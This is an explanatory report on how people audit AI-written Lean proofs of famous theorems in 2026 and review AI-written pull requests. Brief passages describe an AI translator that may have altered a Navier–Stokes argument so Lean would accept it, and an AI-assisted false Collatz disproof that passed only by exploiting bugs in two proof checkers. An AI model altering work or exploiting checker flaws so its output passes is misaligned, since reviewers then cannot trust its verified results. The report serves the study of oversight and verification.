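Lemmas can also save work because other proofs can reuse them. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compared four AI-written libraries with three human-written ones, including Mathlib. The AI-written proofs contained 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem, compared with 0.21 to 0.64 in the human-written libraries. Other proofs cannot reuse these claims because they are stated inside a proof. In two of the AI-written libraries, about half or more of the text belonged to results that the library used exactly once, compared with 31% in Mathlib.

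Purpose explains some of this. Mathlib's contributors also keep an archive of one-off proofs, which has 0.89 claims per theorem, much like the AI-written libraries. But the AI systems marked 14% to 37% of their definitions and theorems as private, so that no other file can use them. In the archive, only 3.3% were private, even though its proofs were written for a single purpose.

### Length that belongs to the theorem

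A proof may be longer than necessary because it repeats itself or because the whole argument takes an indirect route. ProofOptimizer shortened competition proofs by more than half on average. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released in November 2026, went from 17 million lines of Lean to 76,000 within days. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

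Lemmas alone seem to shorten proofs much less. When Fu and colleagues turned parts of machine proofs into reusable lemmas, word counts fell by only 4.5% on one set of problems and 6.5% on another, although the AI judge rated structure and readability higher than for a simpler system. *LeanPolish* (Bourigault, 2026) shortened easier competition proofs by up to 27.5% with small local edits. On 19 harder proofs, a model trained to rewrite the whole text achieved a 5.5% reduction. These results suggest that lemmas improve a proof's organisation more than they reduce its length, and that large reductions usually require a better argument or more powerful commands.

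Nobody can directly measure how long a theorem's proof must be. Finding a shorter proof shows that the extra length was avoidable, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the length was necessary, since someone may find a better argument later. Ruling that out would require checking every possible shorter proof, which is infeasible for all but tiny theorems.

Some theorems may have no short proof. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) discusses a proposal that layers of definitions and lemmas can shorten human mathematics exponentially, but can shorten formal mathematics as a whole much less. If this is right, AI systems that explore beyond the mathematics people have developed could prove theorems that have no readable proof, whatever lemmas are used.

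The Odd Order theorem shows how hard it is to separate avoidable length from necessary length. By this theorem, every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it can be built up in stages from commutative groups. The original proof took 255 pages. In 2012 a human team finished a formal version in Rocq, another proof assistant, with 40,549 lines. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written version in Lean that is about 15 times as long, at 626,021 lines, although both formal versions mainly follow the same two books.

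This ratio does not measure how much of the AI version is unnecessary. The Rocq team's 40,549 lines exclude the library they built on, which had been developed largely for this proof, and the team used a more compact proof language. The ratio also varies from 0.2 to 34.9 between sections of the books, and Nie and colleagues say that line counts cannot separate necessary groundwork from code that could later be removed. But even the human version, after six years of work, has tens of thousands of lines, so better organisation could make the AI version much shorter and still leave more than an auditor would want to read.

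## AI proofs released in 2026: what was checked and what people still had to read

The Lean proof of the Odd Order theorem is 626,021 lines long, but Lean's kernel checks the steps, so people need to read only the formal statement and the definitions it relies on. The part of a computer-checked proof that a person must still read to know what it establishes is called the *audit surface*. In 2026 AI companies released machine-written proofs of many famous open problems, with audit surfaces ranging from a few lines to several thousand. How hard each result was to confirm depended more on the size of its audit surface than on the length of its proof.

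### Four questions about a Lean proof

In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long encouraged colleagues to use Lean, wrote a guide for people who hear that a computer has checked a theorem. On the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he set out four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially one that AI wrote:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
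2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, according to the kernel and other checkers?

Software can answer the last three. The first needs a person who understands both the mathematics and Lean. One of Buzzard's examples is a botched statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, which looks roughly like this:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

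This looks like the claim that no n-th power is the sum of two others when n is greater than 2, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier, like forgetting to remove the second corner in the chessboard puzzle, is more dangerous because the easier theorem can have a valid proof.

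An AI-written file could give a familiar name or symbol a new meaning, so Buzzard asks separately whether the code proves the right statement. Lean's stricter procedure for high-risk proofs rules out such changes of meaning by comparing the theorem with a separately written statement.

Even reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. Stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean currently takes over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which lacks many of the notions involved. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list.

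Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and unprovable. But the proof does not rule out a definition so loose that it lets in groups that do not belong.

### 379 bytes of proof for each byte of statement

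On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results by an internal model, each with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI put the theorem statements in separate files, so Kallel and El Louadi (2026) could compare their size with that of the proofs in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*. The proofs take up 21,581,745 bytes. The statements, which a person has to read, take up 56,901 bytes, about a quarter of one per cent of the release.

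The twelve statement files define many of their own notions, with 218 local definitions for 38 theorem statements. Each file imports Mathlib, whose definitions many people have vetted, but then defines the central notions again. For example, the file on the closest vector problem, which is about how hard it is to find the nearest point in a lattice, defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP. An auditor has to compare every such definition with the standard one. This takes much more work for some results than for others, since the file on spherical codes has 60 definitions and the one on non-sofic groups has three.

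The release also refutes Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns whether one can recover certain infinite groups from algebras built from them. Its statement file has 223 lines, including 22 definitions. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could read it in an afternoon, but certifying it would take days and require a specialist in these algebras who is also fluent in Lean. They found no sign that OpenAI had recruited one. The repository's metadata lists the review status as "agent-reviewed", so they conclude that no human domain expert had checked the statements. A mathematician may have looked at some of them informally.

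A critique of the Connes result, posted within a day, claimed that the groups in the proof don't meet the requirement that every element except the identity have infinitely many conjugates. Four weeks later people were still arguing, and some had asked language models to decide. Kallel and El Louadi treat this as the most demanding kind of audit, because someone would have to go through the proof to check whether its lemmas apply to these groups.

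That seems too pessimistic. By their own account, the formal statement requires the property and defines it in the standard way, so the kernel has already checked that the groups have it, and a reader can answer the critique from the definition alone. Their other example better shows why an expert is needed. The file defines property (T), which is also required, using only representations of limited size, and somebody has to decide whether that limit matters.

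Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no program could take over this reading. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and a person would have to judge whether that version was right. Some human judgment is therefore necessary, but software can reduce how much. If Mathlib already defines a notion, Lean can check a proof that the local definition is equivalent to Mathlib's, and the auditor can then skip the local one.

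### What reviewers of the ten papers found

OpenAI also published the ten results as ordinary written mathematics, and most reviewers read that version. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 existing assessments of individual chapters to find out how much each reviewer had checked, but did not recheck the proofs. None of the assessments reported a confirmed error in a main result. Coverage was uneven, and three of the ten chapters had only one assessment.

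One reported error was only in the reviewer's copy. The chapter on quantum parallel repetition writes the probability of losing a round of a game as the symbol for the probability of winning with a bar over it. Automatic text extraction from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was plausible for the formula without the bar, but a revised audit withdrew it.

The most serious doubts concern the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture. One reviewer recommended minor revisions. The other had no counterexample but wanted major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check. Lean accepts a proof of this result too, so if the formal statement is right, the theorem is true, and the remaining doubt is whether the written argument proves it.

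The written and formal versions of a proof can differ in substance. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up, and found that they do not correspond. A successful Lean check therefore gives no assurance about the written proof, because the AI system that translated it may have changed the argument to get it accepted. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. For an auditor, the comparison is more useful evidence than this worst-case result, which does not show that any particular translation is wrong.

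Later research provided some checks that the reviews had not. By the time of the audit, another researcher had strengthened OpenAI's result on the closest vector problem. OpenAI had shown that it is hard even to find a lattice point whose distance from the target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the minimum, where n is the dimension. The new theorem raises that factor to almost n^(1/8). If the new theorem is valid and uses the same definitions, it implies OpenAI's result.

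Sienicki and Sienicki also cite a separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture. It is a single pair of groups, so it confirms that the conjecture is false but not OpenAI's full theorem, which gives an infinite family. The researcher who produced it worked outside OpenAI's project but had help from one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

### 722 papers in one day

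On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Buzzard says about 45% of the papers included at least some Lean code.

OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues count 14 other proofs that needed repairs, and consider this normal for research at this level.

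None of the withdrawn papers came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code. A single mistake was therefore more likely than not to fall among those papers by chance. A better reason to trust the formalized results is that Lean's kernel would have rejected the sign error. OpenAI warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues," as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside index to the release.

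Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from section 5. A reader who relied only on a "verified in Lean" badge would think the kernel had checked more than it had.

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that people had still not answered all four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to think that any would fail. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised clearer exposition and better citations in future releases. Those changes would help readers, but somebody still has to check the formal statements.

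### A false proof that Lean accepted

Buzzard's fourth question became more pressing in July 2026, when Lean accepted a proof of something false. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in which Lean detected no gaps. De Moura (2026) describes what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

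Lean lets users define new types of object, and such a definition can contain parameters that nothing in the definition uses. In one complicated case, the kernel failed to check these parameters. The disproof contained an invalid expression there and used it to derive a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. An earlier stage of Lean would have caught the expression in ordinary code, so the author had to use code that passes definitions straight to the kernel. Another researcher reduced the trick to a small example and reported it on 28 July, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

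The disproof also passed nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda examined the place that the kernel had missed, but the version used was a week old and had its own bug, which the developers had already fixed. The false proof needed both bugs to pass both checkers. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

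Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questioned the value of such extra checkers in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on the blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. But two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had searched the Lean kernel with a cybersecurity model and found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Because the researcher was looking for bugs, this does not show how often a second checker would stop a false proof in practice.

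By October Lean came with four additional checkers (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The official Lean kernel checked that proof. This is slightly circular, but it would matter only if a bug let through a wrong proof about con-leche and con-leche also had a matching flaw.

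Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He considered the concern still theoretical, but the number of known bugs had risen sharply because AI models had become very good at finding them.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The improved checkers soon had a much larger proof to check. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge released no paper, only a four-page announcement and the Lean code. The code filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Claude had also generated a prose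 version of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge considered it unreadable and did not release it.

For all its length, the proof has a tiny audit surface. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, identifies two files that contain the whole claim, which leaves 175,185 files of supporting proof. For the original hypothesis a reader needs even less, because Mathlib already contained the statement. In ordinary notation it is:

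```
For every complex number s:
    if ζ(s) = 0,
    and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …,
    and s ≠ 1,
    then the real part of s is 1/2.
```

The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary one. The condition that s is not 1 keeps that value out of the theorem. A reader has to understand details like this, but number theorists and Lean experts had already gone through them before the proof existed.

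The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. The certificate answers each of Buzzard's questions.

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | It is Mathlib's own, which experts had carefully vetted. |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. |
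| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a file that imports only Mathlib. |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. |

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that nanoda checked the proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and con-leche in just over three minutes on 64. The exported proof was a 62-gigabyte file, so these runs needed far more memory than an ordinary laptop has. An older version of con-leche could not process the proof because it did not support one of the types involved, but the newer version supported it.

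Rubinstein separately compiled and checked the proof at the University of Waterloo, with no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Both mathematicians used Claude Code for their checks, so an Anthropic tool helped check an Anthropic proof. This would be a concern if the two had not published what others need to repeat the work.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

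Alpöge had expected the argument to become much simpler, perhaps immediately, and thought he might have made many strange and suboptimal choices in it. Volunteers first tried to delete whatever the proof did not use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that automatic trimming could remove only about 8% of the code, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the original. Most of the rest built the tools it needed, including much established mathematics that Mathlib did not yet have.

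Very little of the original code was unused, but rewriting the proof eliminated most of its length. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, posted two new versions, a compact edition of about 76,000 lines of code and a readable edition of about 300,000. The compact edition builds in an hour or two on an ordinary 12-core machine, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server.

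The two editions also show that shorter code can be much harder to read. The edition for human readers has four times as much code as the original and far more comments. Its total length is 477,000 lines, including comments and blank lines. Only one of the original's 175,187 files had comments.

Jay estimates that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This estimate assumes that each line of code corresponds to as much prose as in the 250,000-page version. A line of tightly written code probably needs more explanation, so 1,300 pages is likely too low.

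The rewrite left the statements unchanged, so nobody had to audit them again. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all of them accepted it. Sutherland checked both editions. The shorter versions therefore changed very little for someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they matter mainly to people who want to know why.

### Who had read what by early December

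Readers who wanted to understand why the result holds began with outlines of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components, with one hard estimate at the centre. This estimate is an upper bound on a weighted count of primes, and it holds over arbitrarily distant stretches of the number line. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the critical line, the line where the real part of s is 1/2, the count would exceed the bound somewhere in those stretches. So there can be no such zero, and the function's symmetry then rules out zeros to the left as well.

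For this map, Lean checked the later steps separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption. Dividing the audit this way is useful because a reader who knows classical number theory can study how the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis without understanding Claude's proof of the estimate, which draws on several demanding areas of modern mathematics.

Rubinstein's guide makes a similar division. The first version, released on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, released a day later, had 265. Rubinstein wrote it with Claude, Codex and Gemini, in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. The guide proves the two estimates from published theorems. It only reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright, although the Lean proof covers everything needed. The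 guide is a working draft and lists what remains to be written up.

| Part of the work | Length | Examination by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of the Riemann hypothesis | A few lines | Experts had vetted it before the proof existed |
| Original Lean proof | 17 million lines | Programs checked all of it; people studied selected parts |
| Compact and readable editions | 76,000 and 300,000 lines | Programs checked both; nobody had reported a full reading |
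| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | A draft, with the main inequality still unproved |

Alpöge had not mastered the whole argument either. He had guided the overall approach, but wrote that he was presenting a complete proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and that Claude was the expert on some parts. Mathematicians were therefore certain of the theorem although, as far as was publicly known, no person understood the entire proof, and whether that is good enough is disputed.

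If a specialist needed a minute to read each line of Lean, the original would take more than 140 years of full-time work, and the compact edition about 32 weeks. A small group could manage the compact edition, especially if they split up the components. But a minute per line is only a guess, and compact code may take much longer per line.

### Fermat's Last Theorem, where people had already read a proof

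Like the Riemann proof, Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is a huge AI-written library from 2026. Anthropic announced it in September, according to the timeline kept by the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Claude's code was 13 million lines long. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, and he first tried to compile it on his own machine, in an isolated environment in case the code did something harmful. The machine soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

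The two libraries are similar in size, but a mathematician can learn why Fermat's Last Theorem holds without reading its Lean code. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved the theorem in papers published in the 1990s, and number theorists have studied, taught and extended that proof ever since. The formalization adds assurance that the long human argument has no unnoticed gaps. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean code came first and was the only complete proof, so every human account has to be worked out from it.

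Fermat's Last Theorem is also one of the easiest theorems to state. Apart from the trap with zero, the formal statement needs only whole numbers and powers. Buzzard's difficulties were with computer memory. Money can solve that kind of problem, and Anthropic had solved his by lending a machine.

### Audit cost when nobody volunteers

Kallel and El Louadi offer a simple model of what happens when proofs become cheap. Let g be the cost of producing one machine-checked result and B the money available for this. Let a be the number of expert hours needed to audit one formal statement, and H the hours that experts in the field can spare in a year. Then:

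```
results produced per year = B / g
results audited per year  = H / a
```

OpenAI reported that its August results cost less than $2,000 per problem. At $2,000 each, $200,000 pays for 100 results. If the experts in a field can spare 400 hours and each audit takes 20 hours, they can audit 20 of those results. At half the cost, the same money would pay for 200 results, but the experts could still audit only 20.

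The model treats the audit effort, a, as roughly fixed, but the 2026 cases suggest that it varies enormously. It was close to zero for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had the statement and experts had vetted it. For the Connes result, whose proof is far shorter, Kallel and El Louadi expected an audit to take a specialist days. Moving common definitions into Mathlib would reduce a for every later result that uses them, because someone would have to review each definition only once.

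Famous results also attract more volunteers to check them. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day, and several mathematicians wrote guides to it or drew maps of it. After OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in May 2026, five mathematicians published a short version of the disproof that they had checked themselves on the day of the announcement. Most of the 722 papers from October had no such volunteers. Auditing the 290 formalized theorems at one per afternoon would take a single expert more than a working year, and no single expert knows all the fields involved.

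Two cases are too few to establish Kallel and El Louadi's explanation for the contrast between the unit distance result and the Connes dispute, which is that people and programs had checked them in different ways. The problems also differed in how many mathematicians could follow the argument, and a dispute can start because somebody posts a bad critique. The famous proofs also don't provide an error rate for ordinary ones, since people chose to examine them because they were famous. Estimating that rate would require auditing a random sample of the October papers, preferably with a few deliberately faulty statements mixed in to see how many the auditors catch.

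## What AI-written code costs its reviewers

Most software has no formal statement for a kernel to check it against, so teams rely on tests and code review. A developer who wants to change a program submits a *pull request*, a set of proposed edits with a description of their purpose. Another developer, the reviewer, reads the edits, asks questions and decides whether to approve them for merging into the shared code. AI tools now write many of these pull requests, and reviewers must judge more than whether the code works.

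### Working code that takes time to accept

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked developers to review code that included a Python function, rewritten here with the same oddities. It converts temperatures from Celsius to kelvins, with an `is_difference` option for temperature differences.

```
def to_kelvin(temp, is_difference=False):
    # Converts Celsius to Fahrenheit
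    if is_difference:
        return temp
    return temp if is_difference else temp + 273.15
```

The function gives the right answer for every possible temperature. It adds 273.15 to Celsius temperatures to convert them to kelvins, and returns temperature differences unchanged because a rise of 10 degrees Celsius is also a rise of 10 kelvins. But the comment mentions Fahrenheit, and the last line checks again for a difference, which the function has already handled. A reviewer has to figure out whether the comment or the code is wrong, and whether the extra check is there for a reason. An author who understood the function could answer both questions in seconds. If the author pasted it in without reading it, the reviewer has to work out what the code was meant to do from the rest of the program.

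Tests are little help with this. The function passes a test that 0°C becomes 273.15 kelvins, but tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. If a faulty sensor reports −300°C, which is below absolute zero, the function returns −26.85 without raising an error. This may be harmless if another part of the program rejects such readings, so the reviewer has to know both the function and the system around it.

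The same problem can be more serious in a large product. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer whose team had merged an AI-written fix to an email program. The fix solved the problem it was meant to solve, but the team realised only after merging it that it would disrupt the way almost everyone views their mail.

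A reviewer may also ask whether the program already has a function that does the job, and who will maintain the new one. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses *reviewability* to mean how far a pull request gives reviewers the context, evidence and human contact they need. A correct change can still be hard to review, and an author can make an unfinished one easy to review by explaining what it is for and what is still uncertain. Reviewability is broader than legibility because it depends partly on whether anybody can answer questions about the code.

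### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed field data come from one software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

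| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer therefore doubled, but AI may not have caused all the increase. Because early adopters of AI were already far more productive than their co-workers, He and colleagues did not compare users with non-users. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose use of AI had not changed. By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching 46% above the earlier level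 by April 2026. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% to 18%, and neither estimate is statistically firm.

Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Approvals without comment roughly doubled and accounted for most of the extra reviews.

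He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which suggests that reviewers spent longer on them without asking for more rework. AI authorship may not have caused the delay, since developers may have used AI for changes that were harder to review for reasons other than size.

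AI-written changes were also longer, with a median of 66 lines against 41, so the 20% figure leaves out any time the extra length added. Overall times came down in 2026 because the company sent a smaller share of its changes through review with written human comments, not because it reviewed faster. Among merged pull requests that did receive such a comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the increase.

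### What a steady revert rate can mean

To check whether less careful review was letting bad code through, He and colleagues counted *reverts*, pull requests that undo a change already merged. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of reverts per developer was 1.4 times what it would otherwise have been, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, so there were about a fifth fewer reverts per pull request.

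The simplest explanation for the rarity of reverts is that the code was good. Or the AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people would once have caught. But reverts can also be rare when faults are common, because developers revert a change only if they notice a fault and decide that undoing the change is the best response. They are unlikely to revert a change because it duplicates an existing function or will confuse the next person to edit it. And if AI makes repairs easy, they may prefer to add a fix.

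There is a hint of this in the company's data. At the April 2026 level of AI use, there were 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as there would otherwise have been, a larger increase than for any other type. He and his colleagues could not see whether those fixes dealt with old bugs or with faults in new AI-written code, so they checked what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. The developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were doing more work in general and not noticeably more repairs in particular.

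This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence about problems that build up slowly. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. The data also don't show how often developers reverted AI-written changes in particular, because the measure counts pull requests that undo something, not those later undone. Better evidence would come from tracing each bug fix to the change that introduced the bug, or from planting faults in a sample of pull requests and counting the faults that reviewers catch.

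### Whether other projects review AI-written code less

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that develop AI or run prominent AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. For the other pull requests the figure was 46%, so the decline isn't confined to code that people can identify as AI-written. Some of those other pull requests probably also contained AI-written code, because many developers leave no trace of it. If AI-written code is wordier,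 comments per thousand lines could also fall without reviewers writing any less.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), another analysis of GitHub, a site where developers share code, found the opposite trend. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests from AI agents had no human review, but by early 2026 the share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human-written ones. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

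Silent approvals cause a similar difficulty because the public record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully or not at all. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), a study of how people review AI-written pull requests, therefore counts any pull request without comments as unreviewed. By a similar rule, about 60% of the pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied went unreviewed by people even before the increase. Figures from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies define review in the same way.

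### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. The table gives some of the survey answers. For each problem, the first column of figures shows the share of respondents who encounter it in at least half of their reviews, and the other columns show how many think it has become more or less common since AI began writing code.

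| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

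Written descriptions of code changes seem to have improved while authors have become less able to explain their own changes. This is probably because AI tools now write the descriptions too. A model can accurately describe what its code does, but this doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know why the team needs the code. One interviewee often asks authors whether they meant to include some extra feature, and they often say no. A second asks authors why they chose one approach over another and hears "AI just did this and I left it like that."

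Reviewers used to read code less closely when its author had a good record, but a good record is little evidence of quality when the author may not have read the code. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's work. Mathematicians face the same difficulty with AI proofs.

The evidence that AI-written code creates debt later is weaker. Developers use *technical debt* for shortcuts in code that make later work harder, and *cognitive debt* for a team's loss of understanding of its own system. Several interviewees described small regressions, constant patches and AI tools that copy old, bad patterns because they are already in the code. But in Newman and colleagues' survey, 43% agreed that review had become less useful for maintaining an understanding of the code and 38% disagreed, a difference that could be due to chance. Interviewees also complained of repeated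 mistakes and ignored comments, while survey respondents said both had become less common. This contrast may arise because Newman and colleagues mostly chose interviewees with very heavy review loads. Only about 9% of the people they invited to the survey answered it, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

A second survey appears in two October 2026 papers, the one on review costs and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Both report 261 responses, 239 of them usable, with the same breakdown by country and experience, so they describe the same group of people and count as one piece of evidence.

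These 239 reviewers answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said that they initially trust AI-written ones less, and 61% that they require more evidence before approving them. If they were still unsure about part of a change and had no time to check it, 19% would block a human-written change and 44% an AI-written one. Working through the critical cases themselves most often settles the decision for 55% of reviewers when the code is AI-written, compared with 28.5% when it is human-written.

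The survey respondents described what they usually do, and reviewers under pressure may act differently. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, while the share of pull requests with a written human comment fell by almost half. The two results don't contradict each other because they come from different groups of developers, but the survey can't show that AI-written code actually gets stricter review.

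Reviewers in both surveys worried about polished code. A rushed change used to look rushed, with a thin description and few tests. AI can produce a tidy change with a fluent description and passing tests even when no one has thought about it, so reviewers lose those clues. Respondents in *Plausible Is Not Enough* say plausible code is hard to validate without knowing the project and having someone accountable for the code.

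Agarwal and colleagues collected opinions on a larger scale. With the help of a language model, they coded 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, and built a theory of 67 relationships between factors such as review load, code quality and understanding. Its main claim is that whether AI makes review better or worse depends on a team's expertise and how it organises review. The theory is useful for designing studies, but some of its sources are companies that sell AI tools, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the material as argument, not a record of practice.

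### What experiments have measured

The most direct test would be to plant the same bugs in equally correct AI-written and human-written code, then count how many of the bugs reviewers find. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. The closest ones either tested how well people understand code they produced with AI or changed only the label on the code.

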